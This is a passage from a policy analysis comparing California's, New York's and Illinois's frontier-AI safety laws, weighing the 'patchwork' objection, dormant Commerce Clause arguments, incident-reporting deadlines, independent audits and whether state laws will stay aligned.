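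The commission examines rules by category, so it can accept a country's risk-management rules without accepting its reporting rules. The foreign rules need not match the commission's word for word. A dealer that chooses to follow a foreign rule stays registered with the commission, which can still take action if the dealer breaks that rule. New York and California adopted the same principle for incident reports, but the swaps system also recognizes other countries' rules. A regulator can therefore accept another jurisdiction's rules without giving up enforcement. New York's legislature could let DFS recognize parts of California's law in the same way.

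DFS is already dealing with equivalence for stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. In that case, though, a federal regulator would judge New York's rules. The federal GENIUS Act of 2025 lets some issuers operate under state supervision if the state's rules are close enough to the federal ones. In April 2026, the Treasury Department proposed letting states set their own requirements on matters such as reserves and redemption deadlines, provided the results protected customers at least as well as the federal minimum, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild.

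DFS objected that the Treasury's approach was "overly prescriptive" and asked for more discretion. It also drafted a stablecoin regulation that refers directly to the federal statute, which makes it easier to show that the two match. DFS formally proposed that regulation on 22 July, to take effect on the same day as the GENIUS Act, according to Orrick's *NYDFS files formal proposal to align stablecoin oversight with GENIUS Act* (2026). Issuers that DFS had already approved would not need new approval for their existing stablecoins but would have to meet the new requirements.

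Under the RAISE Act, the roles would be reversed, with DFS deciding whether a federal reporting rule was close enough to New York's. A federal agency with a 10-day deadline could object that insisting on New York's 72-hour limit was too prescriptive.

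## The patchwork objection, premise by premise

A developer trains a frontier model once, over several months, and then offers the same model across the country. *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (Frazier, 2025) bases the patchwork objection on that fact. Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, told a House subcommittee on 18 September 2025 that labs "cannot afford to conduct 50 different training runs". If one state's law changes how a lab trains its model, people in every other state get the changed model, or wait longer for it, although they had no vote on the law. Frazier would let states regulate how people use AI within their borders and leave regulation of frontier model development to Congress.

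Other critics stress the cost of compliance. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, warns that a company could in theory face 51 laws on one activity, each with its own definitions, thresholds, deadlines and enforcement, and that startups would suffer most. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, put the legal fees for a simple change to an average startup's privacy policy at $6,000 or more. According to Crenshaw, of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. In his December 2025 executive order, President Trump made the same complaint about fifty different regimes. The argument continued a year later, when a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate took different sides on a panel, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal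 Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

The objection has four premises:

1. States will pass differing laws.
2. The differences impose costs that grow with the number of states.
3. Those costs slow AI development or fall hardest on small firms.
4. Large states end up governing the whole country.

The last premise is about who decides, and it could be true even if compliance cost nothing.

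### Conflict, variation and duplication

People use the word "patchwork" for three different problems, and only one of them makes it impossible to obey every law at once.

Two laws conflict when obeying one means breaking the other. In the 1950s, Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards, while Arkansas required straight ones. A driver going from one state to the other had to change them, which took two to four hours, according to an opinion in the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Court struck down the Illinois rule in 1959.

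Variation means that the laws differ but a company can satisfy all of them by following the strictest. If one state requires a report within three days and another within fifteen, a company that reports by the third day meets both deadlines. A duty that only one state imposes also counts as variation, provided no other state forbids what it requires.

Duplication means doing the same thing several times, such as sending one report to two offices.

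The costs of conflict, variation and duplication also grow differently as more states pass laws. A conflict can force a company to make two versions of a product or leave a state. The cost of variation depends mostly on the strictest law, so a new law that is no stricter adds little beyond the cost of having lawyers read it. The cost of duplication rises with each state that passes a law.

The remaining differences between New York and California fall under these heads as follows.

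| Difference | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident deadline | Variation | A report that meets New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15 days |
| Wording on the framework | Variation | A detailed account of how a company handles risk should satisfy both |
| California's whistleblower channel | Variation | New York does not forbid one |
| New York's registration and fee | Variation | Only New York has them, but they would become duplication if other states copied them |
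| New York's power to write rules | Variation, so far | New reporting duties would add to California's without contradicting them |
| Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Duplication | The same text goes to two offices |
| Penalties | Duplication | Both states can penalize the same false statement |

None of these is a true conflict. The closest case is a federal contract that forbids a disclosure New York requires, but that clash would be between New York's law and the contract, and the law's redaction clause would probably resolve it.

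### Differing laws

The two frontier laws are evidence against the premise that states will pass divergent laws. New York passed a bill quite unlike SB 53, then replaced it with one aligned with SB 53. Tech:NYC, an industry group that had called for a bill closer to California's, described the alignment as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). Illinois has since enacted a third frontier law, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* lists a single definition of a critical safety incident for all three states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, at George Washington University, considers the three laws a "coherent compliance regime", although Illinois alone requires an independent audit. The audit requirement is another variation that companies can comply with, since neither California nor New York prohibits them from hiring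 an auditor.

Some criticism of New York's law is out of date. *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, objects that the RAISE Act requires outside audits and that a shortage of qualified auditors could delay even well-funded companies. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the June 2025 vote. The point about scarce auditors now applies to Illinois.

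Outside frontier safety, the premise is largely true. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which at least 145 became law. Only about one in eight passed, so counting bills overstates the problem, but 145 laws in a year is still a lot. National Law Review's *The Fragmentation Problem* (2025) challenges companies to map their duties under SB 53, Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination, Utah's disclosure rules, Illinois's employment law and a Texas law under which liability depends on intent.

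Colorado's rules are no longer a good example, because the legislature replaced them in May 2026. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that federal officials were still using them as an example in July. Frazier and Thierer had also relied on them, citing a forecast that the Colorado law would reduce employment by more than 30,000 jobs and output by $5.5 billion.

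Hiring software shows why this wider patchwork is harder to manage. According to Fortune, a tool that meets California's requirements for bias testing and four years of records must also go through New York City's independent bias audit, which has its own notice rules. An employer can keep the records and also pay for the audit, so the requirements don't contradict each other, although Fortune says they do. But neither rule is a stricter version of the other, so a company cannot satisfy both by following the stricter one. If another state adds a different rule, the company will have to meet that one separately too.

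SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid this because they require the same things in nearly the same words. Where they differ, it is usually easy to see which is stricter. This is the main practical benefit of rewriting the RAISE Act, and it depends more on shared definitions than on identical deadlines.

Rules on chatbots and deepfakes also vary by state. New York has a law on how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Minnesota has banned technology that makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. A company could comply with Minnesota's ban without retraining its model, either by removing the feature everywhere or by blocking it for users in the state. Developers can often comply with rules on use by adjusting their products to a customer's location. They could not do the same with rules on training, which is why Frazier's argument is stronger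 than most of the examples other critics give.

### Costs that grow with each state

The cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws depends heavily on whether the states accept the same documents, as a hypothetical budget shows. Suppose a large frontier developer spends $1 million a year writing its framework and system cards to the strictest state's standard, and $50,000 on legal review and filing in each state. It would spend $1.1 million with two states and $3.5 million with fifty aligned states. The latter is 0.7% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. If each of the fifty states instead required a separately written set of documents at $1 million per set, the developer would spend $50 million, or 10% of revenue.

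The premise is right that costs grow as more states pass laws, but aligned laws could keep them small even if every state passed one. New York's fee is the exception because it pays for a regulator, and each state would still have its own regulator to fund even if the laws were identical. If New York charged each developer $600,000 a year and all fifty states copied it, each developer would owe $30 million a year, far more than the paperwork would cost.

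Critics also tend to blame the patchwork for burdens that come from regulation itself. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that SB 53's transparency reports could expose trade secrets and impose heavy compliance burdens. A single federal law requiring the same reports would carry the same risks. Whether the reports are worth having is a separate question, and conservatives disagree about it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes this fast.

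Fortune's most striking case involves the same confusion. PerceptIn, which made self-driving vehicles, faced compliance costs of more than $344,000 per deployment project, over twice its research and development costs, and later went out of business. But the safety rules for self-driving vehicles have nothing to do with frontier models. A total compliance bill also doesn't show how much a company would have saved if every state had had the same rules.

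### Small firms and the pace of development

The $500 million revenue threshold exempts most small companies from the heavier duties. Nearly all of the small businesses counted in the Chamber of Commerce's figure have no duties under either law, because they use AI but do not train frontier models.

But the threshold is only a partial answer, because the rules on transparency reports, incident reports and false statements apply to every frontier developer, even a startup with no customers. California's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers also applies to all of them. A small developer has fewer lawyers to share this work, and New York's 72-hour deadline is harder to meet for a company with no one on call at weekends.

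Small developers still have duties under both laws, even though the penalties apply only to large developers. A startup that wants investors or large customers will probably have to assure them that it obeys the law.

Even a "small" company needs a lot of money to reach the 10^26 threshold. Doing so on ten thousand fast chips, at an illustrative price of $2 an hour per chip, would cost about $56 million in computing alone. A company with that budget can also afford a transparency report in two states, and the $6,000 legal bill that Frazier and Thierer describe would be about 0.01% of its computing cost. As computing gets cheaper, though, companies with less money will cross the fixed threshold.

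The claim that state laws slow development has little support in these two statutes. Neither prescribes how to train a model or bars a company from releasing one. A developer might delay a release to finish tests it promised in its framework, but it chose to make that promise, and having two states enforce it instead of one would not lengthen the delay. New York's June text, by contrast, banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, which could have held up a model for the whole country. That text was awaiting Hochul's decision when Frazier testified, and his argument fits it much better than the law she later signed.

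Experience since January 2026 is only weak evidence. Companies kept releasing more capable models with SB 53 in force, but nobody can know how fast they would have moved without it. Also, most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below the compute threshold.

### What privacy laws cost

States have regulated data privacy for years without a general federal law to replace their rules. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) estimated that fifty state privacy laws would cost businesses outside the state that passed each law a total of $98 billion to $112 billion a year. Firms with fewer than 50 workers would bear $20 billion to $23 billion of that. The study came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives money from technology companies and wants Congress to override state privacy laws.

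The calculation had five steps:

1. The researchers drew up a list of 15 privacy restrictions that states had passed between 2003 and 2021, and counted how many each state had.
2. To each state's count they added the restrictions in other states, scaled down according to how much of the country's retail, finance and advertising business those states had.
3. They multiplied the total by a measure of how much each industry depends on data, based on its software spending per worker in 2013.
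4. They compared the resulting index with industry profits, adjusting for the size of each state's economy, the year and the industry. In 3,984 observations, a one-point rise in the index went with a 0.39% fall in profits.
5. They projected the result to a future in which all fifty states had privacy laws, some strict and most mild.

Castro and colleagues describe the result as a "rough cost projection", and it has several weaknesses. They count every restriction equally, although they concede that a right to delete data costs companies more than an audit requirement does. They had no data on trade between states, so they had to guess how far one state's law affects businesses in another. They also did not adjust for lasting differences between states, so anything else unusual about California, which had the strictest rules, could look like an effect of its privacy law.

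The researchers checked their model's estimate of the privacy law's in-state cost in California, $46 billion a year, against a $55 billion estimate prepared for the state's attorney general. They described both figures as annual, but the state's study presented the $55 billion as the cost of initial compliance. Buckeye Institute's *A Federalism Opportunity in A Congressional Failure* (2023) also cites the $55 billion without calling it annual. Because the $55 billion is largely a one-time cost, its similarity to the model's yearly figure does not confirm the model's estimate.

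The study's biggest problem as support for the patchwork objection is that it does not isolate the cost of differences between laws. If a Texas retailer spends money answering Californians' requests to delete their data, the model counts that as an out-of-state cost. A federal law with the same right to deletion would cost the retailer at least as much. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate the cost of duplication from the cost of lawsuits or lost uses of data. Yet the headline of ITIF's press release, *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022), says the patchwork could cost $1 trillion more than a single federal law. That figure is ten years of out-of-state costs, with nothing subtracted for the cost of a federal law.

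Even an accurate estimate of what differing state privacy laws cost would be little help in estimating the cost for frontier AI, because privacy laws cover a vast number of ordinary businesses. If ten frontier developers each spent $10 million a year because state laws differed, the total would be $100 million, about a thousandth of ITIF's lower estimate.

Data-breach laws are a closer comparison to incident reporting because they also require companies to tell people or officials when something has gone wrong. The ITIF study used them to predict how quickly privacy laws would spread. Thirty-two states adopted breach laws in the first five years, 13 more in the next five, and the last five states by 2018. Congress never replaced these laws with one general rule. For years, businesses have tolerated the nuisance of checking dozens of statutes with different deadlines and definitions when they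 lose customers' data across the country.

State privacy laws have also become more alike than the word "patchwork" suggests. Crenshaw (2026) reports that 20 states had comprehensive privacy laws by January 2026 and that most had followed Virginia's model, with California and Maryland as stricter outliers. The Buckeye Institute, a free-market group that repeats ITIF's cost figures, argues that states can fix the privacy patchwork themselves. California is an outlier on privacy, but in frontier AI it wrote the model that others copied.

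### One state's rules for the whole country

Alignment does least to answer the complaint that large states govern everyone else, and may even strengthen it. When a company satisfies every state by following the strictest law, that law becomes the national standard in practice. New York also took most of its text from California, so one legislature's choices now shape the rules in two of the country's largest markets. Together the two states have about a sixth of the American population.

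Frazier compares this to the era before the Constitution, when New York charged fees to ships passing through its waters. He argues that a state's authority ends at its border, however big its economy. States can also have power over companies for reasons other than economic size. *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, a student opinion piece in the Stanford Review, imagines Virginia using the data centers companies have already built there as leverage over them.

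How much a state law's reach beyond its borders matters depends on how it affects people in other states. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a Texan gets the same model as before, along with a public document about its risks. The company may pass on some compliance costs, but they would be tiny when spread across its customers nationwide. A Texan would have a much stronger complaint if New York had kept its power to bar a model's release.

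A state's decision not to regulate frontier models also affects other states. If a model helped someone in Nevada build a biological weapon, the weapon could kill people in California, who have no vote in Nevada. Frazier accepts that AI could make such weapons easier to build, and concludes that only Congress should regulate frontier models. He also denies that inaction by Congress entitles states to act. Until Congress passes a law, his position would leave both Californians and Texans without rules specific to these risks.

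### The dormant Commerce Clause after the pork case

Some critics argue that the Constitution already forbids state laws with such wide effects. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) wrote in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, risk being unconstitutional because their costs beyond the state far outweigh their local benefits. They were writing for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that helped fund the campaign against the RAISE Act.

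The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long read it to limit state laws even when Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The doctrine mainly stops states from favoring their own businesses over out-of-state ones. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

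*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* tested that limit. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Almost all the pork sold in California comes from other states. The producers said the rule would raise farmers' costs by 9.2%, and that keeping pigs meant for California separate was so difficult that farmers across the country would have to comply. They conceded that the law treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike.

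All nine Supreme Court justices rejected the producers' broadest argument, that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. The Court noted that many, perhaps most, state laws influence behavior in other states. The decision removed the simplest constitutional argument against California's influence over AI companies.

The producers also lost on the *Pike* test, but by five votes to four and for reasons that did not command a majority.

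| Justices | Could a court weigh this law's costs against its benefits? | Had the producers alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Barrett | No | Yes |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

Six justices thought courts could weigh a law's burden on interstate commerce against its benefits, and five saw a substantial burden, but only four accepted both points, one short of the majority the producers needed. The *Pike* test survived, and a future challenger might win if it could show a heavier burden on commerce or if the law's benefits were easier to measure.

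Frazier argues that AI is such a case. In his words, "a pig is a pig", whereas a model trained to meet one state's rules differs from a model trained to meet another's. He says the California law did not force outside producers to change their whole production process, but the producers had alleged something close to that and still lost. His better point is that a farmer can in principle raise some pigs for California and others for Iowa, while a lab can't divide a training run. A court might take that seriously if a state dictated how companies trained their models.

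It would not help much against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which don't require changes to the model itself. Chief Justice Roberts, who would have let the pork case continue, distinguished the cost of complying with a law from wider harm to a national market, such as forcing changes on farmers who did not want to sell in California. Writing a framework and filing reports are compliance costs. The similarity of the two laws also makes a challenge harder, because a company can't easily argue that filing the same report a second time is a substantial burden.

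Justice Barrett thought courts could not compare money with a moral objection to cruelty. She might be more willing to weigh the benefits of the AI laws, which are meant to prevent deaths and damage of more than $1 billion, because at least the damage is in dollars. That could help a challenger, who would still have to show that the cost of disclosure clearly exceeded the value of lowering such a risk.

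Justice Kavanaugh suggested other constitutional arguments for future cases, including that a state might have to respect another state's law expressly permitting what the first state forbids. Ohio reportedly had such a law for pig farmers. If a state passed a law expressly allowing AI developers to keep their safety plans secret, a company could try that argument against California.

Trump's executive order lists interference with interstate commerce among the grounds on which the Justice Department's task force may sue states. But when xAI challenged Minnesota's ban in July 2026, it relied only on the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A judge refused to block the law in September, partly because the company had waited three months to sue, and xAI appealed.

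In the pork case, Justice Gorsuch, writing for himself and two others, said that if the industry needed one national rule, the producers were "free to petition Congress to intervene."

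## Whether the state laws will stay aligned

One set of documents can satisfy several states only while legislators keep their laws alike. Two predictions compete over whether they will.

One view is that SB 53 has become a settled template. CSIS describes a possible "lock-in effect", in which the New York and Massachusetts bills moved rapidly toward California's version once it had passed with less opposition. Sponsors may start with tougher bills but tend to drop the most disputed provisions before the final vote, and SB 53 gives them a text to fall back on. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* predicts that more states will "follow the same playbook".

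According to the second view, each state copies the last law and adds to it. Bores implied this when he said SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", and the sponsors' signing-day release called the RAISE Act "a new floor". Legislators have a reason to do this, since an exact copy of another state's law gives them little to announce. MultiState expected safety advocates to push for outside audits in both California and New York.

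Illinois offers the best test so far, because its legislators had both earlier laws in front of them.

### What Illinois copied

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It has the same 10^26 threshold, $500 million revenue test and definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as the New York and California laws. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers it.

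| Provision | Illinois | Closest source |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | How a developer "approaches" the same ten topics | California |
| Whistleblowers | Anonymous internal channel, monthly updates | California |
| City and county rules | Only the state may regulate frontier models | California, in a narrower form |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | New York |
| Registration | Renewed every year | New York, where it lasts two years |
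| Fee | A share of the agency's costs | New York |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | New York |
| Risk summaries in a machine-readable format | Required | None |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |

Illinois usually followed the stricter of the two models, as the second prediction would suggest. But it kept California's "approaches" instead of New York's requirement for detail, and it did not give its agency a power like DFS's to consider new reporting duties.

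Law firms describe the three state laws in opposite ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds "the same core regulatory template" in all three, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) sees "a de facto national framework". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the Illinois act adds to "an emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are defensible, because the definitions have stayed the same across the three laws while the list of duties has grown.

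Illinois legislators had tried other designs first. H.B. 3506 appears, from CSIS's account, to have covered developers based on their spending on computing. A February 2026 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would have created ILCompute, a public computing cloud, and had a state department review the definitions, much as SB 53 does. Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* combined duties for frontier developers with child-protection plans for chatbots. None of this is in the law that Pritzker signed. Legislators settled its wording through four Senate amendments in May, less than two months after New York finished its rewrite. That history fits the template prediction well, except that the law kept the audit.

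### Deadlines and start dates

Illinois requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. New York has that deadline too, but its law also includes a second, which runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company covered by both laws gains little by arguing in New York that it may wait for that determination, because the Illinois deadline doesn't depend on it.

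CSIS lists a 15-day deadline for Illinois, but that is California's figure. The enacted Illinois text sets 72 hours, the same as New York's, so the stricter deadline now applies in two of the three states. The error matters for the lock-in argument because a 15-day deadline would have meant that Illinois had returned to the original template.

A developer can meet all three states' deadlines with one report filed within those 72 hours. It would send the report to four offices, because Illinois requires a report to its attorney general as well as to its emergency agency. All three states give the developer 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger.

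The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. Registration, incident reports, basic transparency reports and whistleblower protections start then, and the framework and audit start a year later. But Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, gives 2028 as the start of the whole law, and the Daily Herald reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

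Because of the staggered dates, a large developer's transparency report during 2027 must summarize risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. California already requires such a framework, so the gap should make little practical difference.

### Who wanted the law

The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, Dougherty reports, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee in April that the company still considered the federal government well placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could lead in "advancing aligned frameworks".

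CSIS says earlier bills shrank largely because industry opposed them. In Illinois, two of the companies most likely to face the audit accepted it, which weakens that explanation. Developers may care more about keeping the definitions consistent than about blocking every new duty.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* lists the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of Illinois SB 315. Writing for NetChoice in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request*, Bos (2026) said it was "misleading" to call the bill aligned with California and New York law. She is right about the bill's audit requirement, which neither of those states has. Dougherty reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first qualifies, but the final text of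 New York's law contains no audit requirement.

Bos asked Pritzker to veto SB 315, or at least to strike the audit through an amendatory veto, but Pritzker signed the bill as passed. An amendatory veto lets an Illinois governor return a bill with specific changes, which take effect if the legislature accepts them. Pritzker could have used it to seek openly, before the bill became law, the kind of rewrite that Hochul obtained through a private redline and a second bill.

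### How the audit works

The duty applies to large frontier developers from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

1. Each year, the developer hires an auditor with demonstrated competence, including access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, and any other material it reasonably needs. The developer may insist on review at its own premises and forbid copying or note-taking.
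3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and disclosure, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general.

A developer that skips the audit risks the act's usual penalties. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) objected that nobody certifies or licenses such auditors and that they have no recognized standards to apply. Bos added that companies can't follow the "generally accepted auditing standards" the act requires if nobody has written any for frontier model safety.

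The objection has some force, but it would have more if auditors had to judge whether a model is safe. An Illinois auditor mainly compares what a company did with what it promised in its own framework. If the company promised to test for help with biological weapons before every release, the auditor can look for records of that test without deciding whether it was the right one. Vague promises are harder to audit, and two auditors could disagree about what counts as substantial compliance.

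Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, which helped shape the bill, raised the opposite concern to Dougherty, that a company could do everything its framework promised, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. He wants outside evaluators to assess a model's risks directly, which would require the agreed standards that CCIA says are missing.

Bos also warned that startups would suffer most and that developers would leave Illinois. But the $500 million revenue test exempts nearly all startups from the audit, and a large developer would gain little by moving, because the audit clause does not depend on where a company is based.

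For now, a company can include the audit in a single compliance program. It can also cite the audit in the frameworks it publishes for California and New York, since those frameworks must cover the use of outside assessors. The company would pay for the audit even if every state had adopted Illinois's law word for word.

### A federal rule that satisfies two states but not the third

Illinois does not accept compliance with California's or New York's law as a substitute for compliance with its own. Like the equivalence clauses in those two states, the one in section 17 of Illinois's law covers only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents. Unlike them, it also requires that the federal rule mandate independent audits of large developers, on terms substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter.

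A federal rule requiring incident reports within 48 hours could therefore qualify under the California and New York laws but not the Illinois law, because it does not require audits. Illinois's condition is also slightly stricter than its own audit requirement. To qualify, a federal audit must cover a developer's incident reporting, but the Illinois audit covers only the section on frameworks and disclosure, which does not include the reporting duty.

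In return, a qualifying federal rule would do more in Illinois. A developer that followed it would count as complying with the whole Illinois act, to the extent that it met the federal requirements, whereas in California and New York the rule would replace only the state's rules on incident reporting. A developer could use the federal rule in place of its Illinois framework but would still need frameworks for the other two states. The state laws therefore differ in the clause meant to prevent duplication with federal law.

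### Follow-up bills in Albany and Sacramento

Seven weeks after Hochul signed the rewrite, Gounardes moved to add an audit requirement to New York's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced on 15 May, would require large developers to hire a "third party verifier" every year. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) followed on 29 July with the same text. The two-year legislative term ends at the end of December, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January if it does not pass before then.

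The bill has the same purpose as Illinois's audit but differs in detail. The verifier would check whether the developer followed its framework, whether its redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements on catastrophic risk were consistent with the findings. The verifier would publish the summary within 60 days of completing the report. In Illinois, the developer must publish the summary within 30 days of receiving the report, and must also publish a redacted copy of the report.

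From 2029, only verifiers accredited by New York's DFS office could do the audits, and the bill gives no credit for another state's audit. It could also start sooner than Illinois's, since it would take effect 30 days after it becomes law or the RAISE Act takes effect, whichever is later.

California enacted two laws on AI auditing, but neither requires audits. Newsom signed both on the same day, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 creates a voluntary system for recognizing independent verification organizations and developing standards for them, according to the California State Senate's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from offering or conducting audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

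The registry may also affect Illinois's audit. Several leading developers are based in California, so a firm that examined one of them there for Illinois might first have to register in California. Virginia could add another credential, since its legislature ordered a study of licensing for independent verifiers. The Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider a bill in early 2027. CCIA had called Virginia's approach more careful because the state would find out whether competent auditors existed before requiring companies to hire them. But if several states create their own licenses, that approach could lead to more fragmentation than Illinois's loosely worded mandate.

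A single audit could still serve every state if one firm held all the credentials and covered all the required subjects. A developer's costs therefore depend more on whether states accept each other's auditors than on whether they require audits. Suppose an audit costs $2 million, and each further state adds $200,000 for extra questions and a separate report. Audits for three states would then cost a developer $2.4 million a year. If no firm qualified in all three and the developer needed three full audits, it would pay $6 million a year, or 1.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

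These bills support the second prediction because they show that provisions sponsors drop to get a first law passed can return once that law is in place. SB 53 gained an audit requirement in July 2025 and lost it before final passage, according to CSIS. New York's legislators had dropped theirs before the June vote. A year later, an audit requirement was law in Illinois and pending again in New York.

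### Massachusetts and Michigan

The Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, is the clearest evidence that other states are using SB 53 as a template. According to CSIS, the bill adopts SB 53's revenue test, casualty threshold and provisions on models that escape control. It also keeps California's 15-day deadline and would require developers only to disclose whether they use outside evaluators. The bill had not passed when CSIS completed its analysis in June 2026.

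Michigan's H.B. 4668 looks more like New York's June text. It covers developers that have spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all their models in the previous twelve months. It requires outside audits but lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents. It also omits loss of control from its list of risks.

If Michigan enacted that text, companies would face a different problem from the one Illinois created. They would have to work out, state by state, which of their models were covered and which risks they had to assess for them. A startup that spent $120 million on training and earned $20 million would be exempt from the heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois but could need an audit in Michigan. A $6 million model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations could be covered only by Michigan's law.

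CSIS thinks the Michigan bill may lose these features as it advances, and says it is not close to approval. Illinois supports that forecast, because legislators there also moved from a spending test to SB 53's definitions. As New York showed, a bill's first draft is a poor guide to the final law, so Michigan would count as a departure from the template only if its legislature passed something like the current text.

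States also have a practical reason to keep the shared definitions. Dougherty reports that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois together account for about 40% of the American AI market. Developers will already have organized their compliance around those three laws, so a fourth state will probably meet more resistance if it writes its own definitions than if it adds a duty.

### If California moves the threshold

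SB 53's yearly review could make the state laws diverge. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. It has good reason to propose a change, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below the 10^26 threshold. The department can only recommend changes, but if California's legislature adopted one, New York and Illinois would keep their old definitions until their own legislatures acted.

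Suppose California extended its law to any model that matched the abilities of the best ones, however much computing it took to train. A developer releasing such a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would have to provide a transparency report and report incidents involving the model under California's law, but not under New York's or Illinois's. If California instead raised the threshold to 10^27, models between the current threshold and the new one would remain covered in New York and Illinois. A company could cope with either change by following the broadest law, but it could no longer decide once, for all three states, whether a model was covered.

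The other states could take a while to catch up. New York's office can recommend updates in its first yearly report, which it will publish in January 2028. Illinois's agency has until 1 January 2029. A legislature could avoid the delay by adopting California's definition of a frontier model along with any future changes to it, but that would let California's legislators change another state's law. Courts in many states treat this as an improper delegation of legislative power.

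### What could hold the states together

So far, the states have aligned their laws mainly through informal coordination. CSIS reports that key state lawmakers coordinated their bills, and that many of the same experts, advocacy groups and companies took part in each state. Shared drafting produced nearly identical definitions in three states within ten months. But it isn't binding, so any legislature can amend its law the following year, and each agency can interpret the same words differently.

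A uniform act is a more formal way to do the same thing. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states, drafts model statutes and recommends them to every legislature. An official text with commentary would give courts and agencies a common source for interpreting terms such as "materially increased catastrophic risk". The commission cannot make a state adopt its text or keep it unchanged. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act of 1979, for example, but New York had still not done so more than four decades later. Uniform acts also usually take years to draft, and the compute threshold may already be out of date.

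Congress has sometimes rewarded states for adopting a uniform text. The federal law on electronic signatures, passed in 2000, lets a state replace the federal rule with its own if it enacts the official version of a uniform act on the subject. A similar provision for frontier AI would give states a reason not to add their own requirements, but Congress would have to enact it.

An interstate compact can bind its members, because it is a contract between states as well as a law in each. Member states could create a joint office to receive every incident report, accredit auditors and interpret the definitions. Insurance regulators have a similar compact, which lets insurers file certain products once with a joint commission and sell them in all member states. California and New York have stayed out of that compact, which suggests that large states are reluctant to give up control over their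 markets.

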